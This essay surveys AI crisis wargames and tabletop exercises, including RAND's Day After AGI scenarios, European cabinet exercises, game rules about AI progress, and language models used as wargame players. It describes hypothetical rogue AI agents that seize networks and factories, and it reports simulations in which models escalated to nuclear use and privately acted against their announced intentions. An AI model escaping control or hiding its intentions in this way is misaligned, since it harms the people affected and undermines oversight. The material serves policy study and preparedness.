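In RAND's AI crisis exercises, 10 to 16 people spend two hours acting as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the meeting. An expert briefs the players on a crisis involving AI and answers their questions. The players then discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a way forward to the president. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and the committee meets again. The players' decisions do not affect what happens next, so the facilitator does not need to make quick rulings.

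RAND calls the series "Day After AGI". Each crisis is both an emergency and a sign that the world may be on the way to transformative AI. Smith and colleagues set the exercises only 12 to 18 months in the future and tell players to assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are now. Players represent the interests of their post but need not imitate anyone who has held it. The researchers doubt that the US government can deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because the effects of AGI are so uncertain. They expect policy to develop through a series of emergencies, which officials can rehearse.

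### Why every group gets the same crisis

RAND first used the method to study the spread of nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes exercises for the US Air Force with more than 200 participants, including officials, military officers, congressional staff and journalists. Groups of 6 to 12 wrote a memo to an imaginary president at each of three points. The first was the day a nuclear crisis broke out, and the second was the day after someone had used a nuclear weapon. For the third, they went back months or years and asked what policies could have made the crisis less likely. Some of the AI exercises also end by returning to an earlier date.

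Millot and colleagues considered a two-sided game, with one group playing the United States and another playing a new nuclear power. They rejected it because each game might have developed differently, making it hard to compare the players' proposed strategies. Running such games would also have distracted the researchers from watching the players.

Because of that choice, players in a Day After exercise never face the results of their decisions, which is the main difference from a game that covers several years. A committee that recommends attacking the wrong country gets the same second briefing as one that waits for better evidence. In the Intelligence Rising game recounted earlier, by contrast, the American players had to deal with the gaps in their own treaty. By Rex Brynen's strict definition, a Day After exercise is a structured discussion, not a game. It can show what experienced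 people want to know and where they disagree, but it barely tests whether their advice would work.

The format is easy to repeat because players need no preparation. Rich Girven of the RAND team wrote in autumn 2025 that the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios. The sessions totaled more than 1,400 player hours, with 13 to 14 people per session, and their aim was "not prediction but preparedness". RAND now reports hundreds of simulations in *"Day After" AGI Games*.

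### Two Moonshots: race China or make a deal?

In October 2025 RAND published the results of six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first briefing, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

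Players often recommended investing capital in AI and relaxing energy regulations to help American companies move faster, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). They also saw ways to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. But they disagreed about how much it would matter if China reached AGI first. Players who thought getting there first would give a country an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

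Much of this disagreement was about whether China could meet its deadline and whether the company really had AGI, which nobody in the room could check. The players also defined AGI differently, which affected how much time they thought they had. Many of their requests were therefore for a government that could judge technical claims itself. The designers had made such requests almost inevitable by building the crisis around two unverified claims, one of them from a company asking for help.

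The split between racing and bargaining is more informative, since players drew opposite conclusions from the same briefings. But the exercise could not show whether China would have agreed to a bargain, because nobody played China. In the AI Futures runs that Thomas Kwa described, by contrast, a government that wanted a pause had to persuade other players.

### Robot Insurgency: who is attacking?

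RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the last run were current or former officials, compared with one of the 12 in the run before it.

The first briefing describes a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, investigators trace the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

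What the players wanted to do in the first stage depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI spreading |

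The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. The players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening critical infrastructure's defences and isolating data centres the attackers might have compromised.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the government needs to be able to identify an attacker quickly. But they had withheld the attacker's identity and listed this uncertainty among the matters players would have to deal with, so players unsurprisingly asked for better ways to identify attackers. The conflict between the responses is a more useful result because it shows how dangerous a wrong guess could be, and anyone can check that reasoning without having played.

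After learning that the attacker was an AI, all four groups wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. Every group wanted to shut down only the most vulnerable machines. The players doubted that the government could do this and realised they would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. They also wanted backups for critical infrastructure and a private channel to China, set up before any crisis.

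Players in only one run pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications they would need to coordinate their response. A real committee could easily miss this problem too, and a two-hour rehearsal could reveal that before a crisis. Two groups discussed what the public should do, but neither reached agreement. Some players wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

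Smith and colleagues present these results as an initial view and warn that their list of needs is not exhaustive. They made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs, and they inferred some of the needs from the discussion rather than from players' direct requests. Their report pools the four discussions and omits each committee's final advice, so readers cannot tell how many committees would have acted against China. In future runs, the researchers may give players a quick way to identify the attacker, or better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the first four would give some indication of whether the things players asked for would help them.

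A larger set of exercises used the Viral Uplift scenario, in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed by AI. The virus causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants. Players disagreed about whether AI transforms the biological threat or only adds to it, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This recommendation depends less on the scenario than most, because early warning would also help against a natural outbreak.

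### European cabinets and their national champion

The European exercises put players in a more awkward position, because their own government had paid for the AI causing the crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

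In the story, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second stage, a competitor's open-weight model appears, which anyone can download and run. It is just as capable and has few safeguards. The government had some leverage over FlowGPT's developer, but this does not help it deal with the new model.

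The officials had to decide when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis and whether to act against FlowGPT's developer. Acting against the developer would mean admitting their own failure and harming a company they considered a strategic asset. They discussed restricting access to the model and simulating attacks on critical systems to prepare for real ones. They also debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries.

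These questions dominated the discussion in all three countries. Without an agreed threshold for a crisis, officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. National agencies had no overall assessment of which systems were exposed to AI-enabled attacks, so the players could not decide what to protect first. They could not test the model independently and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. International negotiations were too slow to help.

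Participants wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance and to build their own technical expertise. They also saw public funding and government contracts as ways to get more information from developers. For crisis communication, they preferred specific, practical advice for the people and organisations most at risk over general warnings or silence.

All three groups had the same story, so their agreement does not show that the three governments would behave alike. A government with no stake in the developer would find it much easier to act against the company. Reliance on the developer's word is a stronger finding because it came up in different circumstances. The Two Moonshots players had to judge a company's claim while deciding whether to help the company, and the European officials had to do so while deciding whether to restrain one. In Robot Insurgency, many players noted that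 most AI expertise is in the private sector, so the government might need to work with AI companies just to understand the attack. However, RAND researchers helped design all three scenarios, and a team that expects governments to depend on companies may write that dependence into its scenarios.

### Several crises at once

On 8 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a crisis exercise alongside a symposium in Washington. Its report, *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), describes a scenario that opens with ambiguous intelligence that an AI company may have lost control of a system. Signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure follow, then the possibility that China has discovered AGI. Participants played American agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors such as China. They had to decide how far to trust the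 intelligence, how to contain the danger and what response would be proportionate.

One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and that it seemed impossible to write one that covered them all. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded more cautiously that existing crisis responses may not suit the speed and ambiguity of threats from AI. Huang's remark is weak evidence about what governments have prepared, because someone at a symposium may not know about classified plans. The scenario also combined so many emergencies that few existing plans could have covered it.

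*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an exercise in which members of two US House committees played the American government during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government and responded to their moves.

### What AI companies prepare for

On 9 October 2026, the technology site Futurism reported that OpenAI was rehearsing its response to a public revolt after an AI disaster. The article, Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, credits an Axios story from that morning, Curi (2026), *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. The Axios story covers the whole industry and reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working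 through scenarios for a public and political revolt.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss various scenarios, and does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. The statement did not mention a revolt, and Anthropic declined to comment, so that part of the story depends on Axios's reporting. It is also unclear whether the companies played anything like a wargame. Curi mentioned the Pentagon's war games as a comparison, but Wilkins called the companies' own planning "Pentagon-style 'war games'".

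The executives thought the most likely disaster was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The planners assumed that Democrats would do well in the November midterm elections and then move quickly to shut down AI. They expected a shutdown to be difficult because many members of Congress know little about AI, the economy depends heavily on building data centres, and anyone can already download capable models. The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. The companies wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

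RAND's players had to decide how to stop an attack, while these executives were preparing for what Congress might do to their companies afterwards. The European exercises suggest why the executives' briefings could matter. If a government depends on developers for its facts during a crisis, companies that have already briefed legislators will have even more influence over how those legislators understand the crisis. That could help Congress act sensibly, but it could also make it harder for members to recognise when a company's advice serves its own interests.

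### Have the exercises changed anything?

Most of these exercises ended with a list of things governments should have, but governments may not acquire them. RAND planned further runs, and the Institute for Security and Technology is using its results in research on human oversight of AI.

Exercises run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had a clearer practical result. They brought government and industry together to find weaknesses in their plans for AI incidents and in how they share information, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, drawing on two such exercises held in 2024. This is a documented but modest change in preparation. The playbook is voluntary, and CISA might have written something similar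 without the exercises.

CISA had an advantage over a think tank because it and its partners could change the plans it was working on. Government was also involved from the start in a Canadian exercise. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted the full-day event in spring 2025 with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. The discussion therefore reached people who could act on it, but that does not show whether they acted.

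An earlier use of the Day After method shows how hard it is to judge whether such advice has had any effect. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six runs held in the first half of 1995 to support a Pentagon board. Senior officials and industry representatives faced cyberattacks during a conflict with Iran. The players found that the United States might not know who was attacking it, and they liked the idea of a minimum set of information systems that would keep the country functioning. Thirty years later, the Robot Insurgency players also asked for a way to identify attackers and for backup systems.

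The government may have failed to close these gaps, but almost any committee facing a mysterious cyberattack will ask for better intelligence and more backups, however much it already has. To find out whether the gaps existed, someone would have to compare the players' requests with the plans and equipment the government had at the time, some of which may be secret.

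## How do the rules build in beliefs about AI progress?

An exercise that covers several years needs rules for how fast AI advances, what holds it back and when the story ends. Nobody knows how AI will develop, so the designers have to base these rules on their own beliefs. Players can easily miss those beliefs because the rules take the form of ordinary cards, dice and turns.

### The beliefs behind the mechanics

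Intelligence Rising's fixed technology tree reflects a belief that AI progress has a known order. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the team that built the tree in 2019 and 2020 intended it as a fairly accurate picture of the coming decades. Players cannot discover a method that isn't on a card unless they persuade the facilitator to allow it. A designer who expected the next big advance to come from an unfamiliar direction might leave some cards blank.

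The rules also set the speed of AI progress, which could be wrong even if the order of developments is right. Adler explains in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that AI abilities in the AI Futures Project's exercise improve at the pace forecast in AI 2027. Governments can sometimes agree to a pause, as they did in one of the runs described earlier, but otherwise the players cannot change the timetable. This fits the view that competition will drive development forward whatever any one company decides. Players of Intelligence Rising have more influence over the pace, because talent and dice decide when a project succeeds. But the designers largely settled how soon transformative AI could arrive when they chose a short technology tree and two-year turns. CSER reports that games often span ten to fourteen years, ending in the 2030s.

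The rules also determine what limits progress. In Intelligence Rising the limit is talent, so a country can slow a rival by hiring away its researchers or attacking them, as China did when it cut Alphabet to a single unit of talent. Computing power matters more in the AI Futures exercise, where AI systems do much of the research. In the "Optimal China" run, conventional missiles hit data centres and destroyed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then became even more important, because a month of its chip production was now a larger share of the computing power that remained. Players attack whatever the rules make scarce, so neither game is good evidence about whether researchers or chips are the real bottleneck.

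Assumptions about chip supply can also go out of date. Gruetzemacher and colleagues assumed in their games that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC would have new factories running in Arizona by 2026 or 2027. They later noted that a delay to 2028 could make dependence on Taiwan worse than the games had suggested.

Safety research uses up talent too. With the dice from the earlier worked turn, a company that moves two of its five talent from its next advance to safety cuts its chance of getting that advance from 87% to 70%. Under this rule, safety work always slows a company's progress. In practice, some safety work has helped companies commercially. Companies trained language models on people's ratings of the models' answers partly to make them less harmful, and this also made the models more useful products. If a safety card in the game also raised a company's budget, players would have less reason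 to neglect safety.

The online rules assume that one team would control radically transformative AI, because whichever team develops it safely wins. CSER's definition leaves that open, since it covers only how broad the AI's effects are and how hard they are to reverse. Players often objected to a similar idea, that one company could become rich enough to "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought the objection might reflect a realistic view of markets or a failure to imagine an extreme outcome, and cited the East India Company as a precedent for such an outcome.

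Finally, a game with two governments and two companies builds in the belief that a few powerful actors will decide what happens. A treaty among all the players needs just four signatures. Start-ups appear in Intelligence Rising only as outside shocks.

### The final safety roll

These beliefs interact, and the roll that decides whether transformative AI is safe is a good place to see it. Suppose each team that deploys such a system has a 0.7 chance of being safe. This number is purely illustrative, because nobody has measured the real one. Suppose also that the teams' chances are independent and that one unsafe system ruins the outcome for everyone. A good ending then requires all *n* teams to succeed, so

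P(good ending) = 0.7^*n*

The chance that every deployed AI is safe is 70% with one team, 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% with two and 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% with three. For three teams to reach 70% together, each team's AI would need about an 89% chance of being safe. A player who does this calculation will want as few teams as possible to deploy, and might support a treaty, a monopoly or an attack on a rival to limit the number.

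If the teams share a single safety solution, it either works for all of them or fails for all of them, so the chance of a good ending stays at 70% however many deploy. There is then no safety reason to limit the number of teams.

A third rule would reverse the advice. If one safe system could protect the world from all the unsafe ones, disaster would happen only if every team failed, and the chance of a good ending would be 1 − 0.3^*n*.

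| Teams deploying | One unsafe system ruins everything | All teams share one safety solution | One safe system protects everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 70% | 91% |
| 3 | 34% | 70% | 97% |

Each team's level of care is the same in every column. The differences come from the designer's beliefs about how failures are connected and whether a good AI can defend against a bad one.

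Equal chances are another simplification. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect some companies and states to be far ahead of others on safety. A leader may keep its safety research secret for fear of revealing how to build a more capable system, and a rival may lack the time or skill to adapt what the leader publishes. If one team has a 90% chance of success and the other 50%, the chance that both succeed is 45%, slightly lower than the 49% for two teams at 70%. If the weaker team could adopt the stronger one's solution in full, the chance would rise to 90%. So the gain from sharing depends a lot on whether the recipient can use what it receives. A single die roll at the end leaves this out.

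The timing of the roll also matters, because a single roll at the end puts most of the danger in the last system. This makes a late pause look more useful than it would if an earlier model could cause the disaster. The designer who wanted to expand The Endgame, the Berkeley megagame, proposed that every new model earn money for its developer but also carry some chance of being dangerous, so that the risk would build up with each release.

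### A pace its designers thought too fast

In the first structured version of Intelligence Rising, the designers deliberately made AI progress faster than their own median estimates, the dates by which they thought each advance was as likely as not to have happened. They wanted players to leave thinking that AI might advance faster than they had expected. They also chose a short timeline to keep the politics familiar, because Avin and colleagues doubted that they could run a realistic role-play set in the politics of 2050 or 2100. They acknowledged that fast progress was "in no way certain" and said that they stressed the game's bias towards it in every debrief.

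By 2024 the designers had changed their minds about the pace of AI progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported "to our chagrin" that the sped-up version was more accurate than they had expected. The game included a boom in popular AI products, though they had not foreseen ChatGPT specifically. They also called the technology tree a surprisingly reasonable approximation of progress up to 2024.

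This is only limited evidence in the game's favour, because the judgement came from people who had built and run the game, in a study of facilitators' reflections rather than a scored test of predictions. The designers had also chosen the pace for its effect on players, so its accuracy was partly luck. That accuracy may be better evidence that their original forecasts were too slow than that the game predicts well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that experts and professional forecasters had also underestimated progress.

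Evidence from 2026 also favours a fast pace. In April the AI Futures Project reported that it expected advanced AI sooner than it had three months earlier, partly because of results from newly evaluated models. But evidence up to 2026 can test only the earlier part of the game's story, not its ending, in which one team's AI determines the future.

The game's choice of companies has aged less well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledged that it followed big firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft while small start-ups were producing the most innovative technology and the best products. They also cited the growing role of OpenAI's Sam Altman, who was trying to raise trillions of dollars, as an example of something a game can hardly anticipate. The designers had partly updated the choice of companies by 2025, when a team could play as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A few companies still build the strongest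 models, so the assumption that a small group leads has held up better than the original choice of companies.

Open-weight models are harder to represent in the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention this difficulty with the rise of two developers, Meta and the French company Mistral. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so if a developer released transformative AI as one, four signatures would no longer cover everyone able to deploy it. Under the harshest safety rule above, the chance of a good ending with ten independent deployers would be only 3%.

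How much a narrow lead over rivals matters depends on another assumption about the pace of AI progress. If AI advances steadily, the leader has little chance to turn that lead into lasting power, but if AI greatly speeds up AI research, even a short lead could be enough.

In March 2025 Axios reported that the state of the art in AI was changing too fast for the makers of Intelligence Rising to keep the game current.

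### How wargames and AI 2027 shaped each other

Before publishing AI 2027, the AI Futures Project ran more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people and drew on them to write the scenario. The scenario now sets the starting point and pace of the games.

The games probably influenced the scenario's pace less than this loop might suggest. The scenario's summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists trend extrapolations and expert feedback alongside wargames. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, also provided independent forecasts of when AI would reach certain levels and how quickly it would improve after that. Someone who played in one of the early exercises recalled that the exercises helped show what non-obvious things might happen along the way. Role-play is better suited to that purpose, because it can suggest how a president might react to a stolen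 AI but is little help in estimating how long the AI takes to build.

Events can pass between scenarios and games more easily than dates can. In AI 2027, China steals the leading American AI's weights, and the exercise normally begins after the theft. Contrary Research, part of the venture capital firm Contrary, then used a world inspired by AI 2027 for a game at a retreat. In that game, China takes the weights in a coordinated two-hour cyberattack, and by late 2027 AI systems are making a year's progress every week. The players' briefing includes the line "This is the trajectory the world is on", but also a note that their actions will change it.

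A person who reads the scenario, hears about the AI Futures runs and then plays at the retreat encounters the same theft three times, but these are not three independent reasons to expect one. The expectation may still be right. The AI Futures Project argues separately that no AI company is likely to have good enough security to stop China in the near future. The expectation should rest on that argument, since further runs that start after the theft add no evidence that one will happen.

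The pace of the exercise also differs from the group's own forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, based on measurements from outside the exercise. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The exercise opens in April 2027 with a similar milestone, a superhuman AI programmer, already reached, about a year before Kokotajlo's revised median.

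A fast scenario can be worth rehearsing even if it is not the most likely one, because a government would have less time to prepare for it. The organisers only need to tell players that they chose it for this reason.

### In defence of explicit rules

Rules have to simplify, because a game that tried to include every company, chip factory and election would be unplayable. Without written rules, a game would still reflect its designers' beliefs. In the early free-form games, Avin and colleagues followed research on AI and AI strategy to try to keep the facilitator's judgement sound, but players had no way to inspect what the facilitator believed. They could dispute a ruling in the debrief, but not any reasons the facilitator left unstated. When written rules specify a die and a target number, a critic can recalculate the odds, as in the table above.

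Written scenarios have the same advantage. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing a policy by working through what it would do in a particular future. For example, a law that makes AI developers pay for the harm they cause might prevent some risky early releases but not help later in a scenario where AI escapes control. A supporter of the law could reply that criminals misusing AI are the more likely danger, and that the courts would survive long enough to make the developer pay. The two sides would then argue about which future is more plausible, which is more useful than trading general opinions about liability.

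The AI Futures Project has invited criticism of AI 2027. It offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. In February 2026 it also published a grading of the scenario's predictions for 2025, a check that isn't possible when a facilitator's expectations are left unstated.

This defence holds only for rules that people can read. The AI Futures exercise has no public rulebook, and the makers of Intelligence Rising released introductory slides for the online game but kept many of the other rules private. Outsiders can criticise the published scenario but not the odds a facilitator uses when a player tries to shut down a data centre. Players can see more, but in a half-hour round they are busy with the current crisis and can easily mistake a number on a card for an established fact.

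### Changing one rule at a time

The most direct way to test how much a conclusion depends on a rule is to change only that rule and play again. Suppose several groups finish Intelligence Rising convinced that governments must agree a treaty before AI becomes very capable. The organisers could slow progress by doubling the number of levels in the technology tree, while keeping the same teams, starting scores and other rules. They would also need to let the games run longer, or the slower games might end before any danger appeared.

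They would need more than one run of each version, because the players differ too. RAND's four runs of Robot Insurgency give some idea how much discussions vary when the scenario stays nearly the same. With only a few runs, chance can look like an effect of pace. If five games were played at each pace, and five of the ten were going to end in disaster regardless of pace, chance alone would put at least four of the five disasters at the same pace about one time in five.

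Some rules can be tested without players. The table of safety rolls shows that "fewer teams are safer" depends on failures being independent and on one unsafe system being enough to cause disaster. Anyone who recommends limiting the number of AI developers based on such a game therefore needs evidence from outside the game for both assumptions.

To vary the pace of AI progress, game designers could borrow existing scenarios. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, describes five, ranging from a new AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The scenarios differ in more than speed, so they would test the effect of pace less precisely than a longer technology tree would. But if players still wanted an early treaty during an AI winter, their reasons could hardly depend on rapid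 progress. If they wanted one only in the intelligence explosion, the organisers should present the treaty as advice for a world in which AI advances very quickly.

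## Who takes part, and can language models take their place?

Changing one rule at a time works only if the players stay comparable, and the players of AI futures exercises are an unusual group. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the 43 games of Intelligence Rising in their study, which took place between September 2020 and July 2024. In 38 of them, an existing group arranged a game for its own members:

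| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and other non-governmental organisations | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Training courses outside universities | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

The remaining five games took place at conferences held by effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. Most of them are strongly interested in the risks of AI, and many work on the subject. Each conference game had 20 to 60 players, while the group games usually had 8 to 12. The conference players did not know each other beforehand.

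The study counts 22 paid and 17 unpaid games among the 38, which adds up to 39. According to its appendix, the extra one is a conference game held in the United States in March 2023. It is included in the 22, so clients paid for 21 of the 38 group games.

Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, three in Belgium, two in Sweden, and one each in France and Singapore. The other eight took place entirely online. None of the listed locations is in China, although every game needs people to play the Chinese government.

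Most players knew more about AI than the general public. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Another 14 had at least a couple of players from one of these groups. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this expertise made the players' actions more realistic, and it probably did for those playing AI companies. But the list has no category for government bodies. Some officials may have played with a think tank or in one of the "other" games, but there is little sign that the people playing presidents and defence ministers had experience working around such leaders.

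Other exercises involve more people from government. Officials made up a third of the players in RAND's four Robot Insurgency runs and all of the players in the European cabinet exercises. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a set of wargames about AI in nuclear crises, used players with at least ten years of experience in national security. The AI Futures Project draws on congressional staff, journalists and researchers at AI companies. Officials generally take part in short exercises about a single crisis. The games that cover years of AI development, and produce the striking stories about races and broken treaties, rely more on people who already work on AI or hope to.

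### Invitations, roles and empty seats

An organiser decides whom to invite, which role to give each person, and which actors to leave out of the game. Each decision can affect the outcome differently.

Most groups that played Intelligence Rising were recruited by word of mouth among people interested in AI strategy and risk. Players tended to be young, well educated and fairly affluent. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect the players' own opinions, or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. In groups with no prior interest in AI, there might be no team that champions safety.

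The facilitators offered almost every team that was about to deploy radically transformative AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns, and no team took it. The bias in the invitations doesn't explain this result, because it favored players who worry about AI safety, and they should be more inclined than most to wait. The rules are a more likely explanation, since a team that waits may lose to one that doesn't.

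Role assignments matter because players' professional backgrounds affect how they play. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, people with technical backgrounds often concentrated on research and new capabilities, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. If an organiser puts the engineers in the company teams and the policy specialists in the government teams, as seems natural, the companies will push ahead with research while the governments draft agreements, and some of that contrast will come from the players' backgrounds rather than their roles. Swapping the two groups in a second game would give some idea how much.

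The designers of Intelligence Rising defend leaving most of the world out of the game. In the early free-form games, they tried teams that neither had advanced AI research nor could directly govern it, but these teams had very few useful actions and tended not to affect the outcome much. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that a few powerful players can produce a fairly plausible story, though they would like to see a larger wargame with many more actors.

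The structured rules could not have caused this, because they did not exist yet, but even a game with almost no rules has a set-up. A facilitator decided what each action achieved, and the story usually ended when radically transformative AI appeared. In such a game, a trade union matters only if the facilitator believes that a strike would slow an AI company down. The finding therefore shows that well-informed people expected unions and campaigners to have little influence. They may be right, but the 43 later games could not have shown that they were wrong, because by then those actors had no seats.

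Taiwan is the most awkward omission. In around a third of the most recent games, the contest for computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and Chinese forces took over the island's chip factories. Nobody played Taiwan, whose leaders might have disabled the factories first or bargained over who would receive the chips. The twelve-player AI Futures run did include a Taiwanese role. Organisers could test the effect of other absent actors by adding one with a specific power, such as a court that can suspend an AI product for a turn, and seeing whether the companies change their plans.

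### When can students stand in for officials?

Senior officials are hard to recruit, so many exercises use students or junior staff. The forecasting work of Kesten Green and colleagues, discussed earlier, offers some support for this practice. In the conflicts they studied, expertise seemed to improve forecasts less than interacting with someone who pushed back.

Two runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency game allow a rough comparison between analysts and officials, though RAND did not design them for that purpose. The third group was almost all analysts and the fourth was all current or former officials, but both favoured only a limited shutdown of machines. The analysts were not novices, though, and two runs are too few to rule out large differences.

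Students are an acceptable substitute when the game itself makes the relevant pressures clear. For example, most people can feel the temptation to break a treaty if a rival is about to win. Students can also show whether a rule is confusing, or whether adding a hotline between two governments changes how a group plays, provided that similar students play with and without the hotline.

Students are a poor substitute when the answer depends on knowing how an institution works. A student might order a shutdown of infected machines, and a facilitator in a hurry might let it succeed, even though RAND's players doubted the government could carry one out. A real minister who has publicly backed an AI company could also damage their career by admitting a mistake, whereas a student playing the minister has only read about that risk on a role card.

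The clearest check would be to have officials and students play the same game with the same briefing. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison for another substitute, language models. In the study, eight models played through a dispute over Greenland. It proposes giving policy students or experts the same role descriptions and the same eight actions to choose from.

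### Language models as players

Language models are attractive as players because they can play hundreds of games in a few hours and leave a written record of every move. A game with human players needs a dozen busy people for an afternoon.

In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models through a simulated conflict between nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons, according to a brief on the work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). The most aggressive and erratic model was the only one not trained with human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings to steer a model's answers.

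Unlike that study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human players. Teams drawn from 107 national security experts worked through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and models then simulated such teams. The human and simulated teams broadly agreed at a high level but differed in individual actions. The models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. Giving the simulated players extreme traits, such as pacifism, made no significant difference to what their teams did. When a model wrote out a team's discussion, the members got along implausibly well.

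The lack of disagreement may matter more than the aggression. Real teams contain people who sulk, misunderstand each other or refuse to sign, and games assign several people to one government partly to see how such disagreements affect a decision.

The models in both studies are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer ones in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. It had 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

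Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95% of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and never beat another model, but it used them in every game with a deadline and won 75% of those games. Claude, by contrast, won every open-ended game against another model but only a third of those with a deadline. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from the rest of the story. Even so, testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have given a badly mistaken idea of how it behaves.

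Some of the most dramatic results depended on the game's design. Both times GPT-5.2 launched an all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a lesser action and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. Payne calls Gemini "the madman" because it cultivated a reputation for unpredictability. But the briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so a model playing that leader was partly following instructions.

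### Where does the escalation come from?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describe a small experiment in which language models played two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. The countries carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the countries again avoided war. When they finally gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

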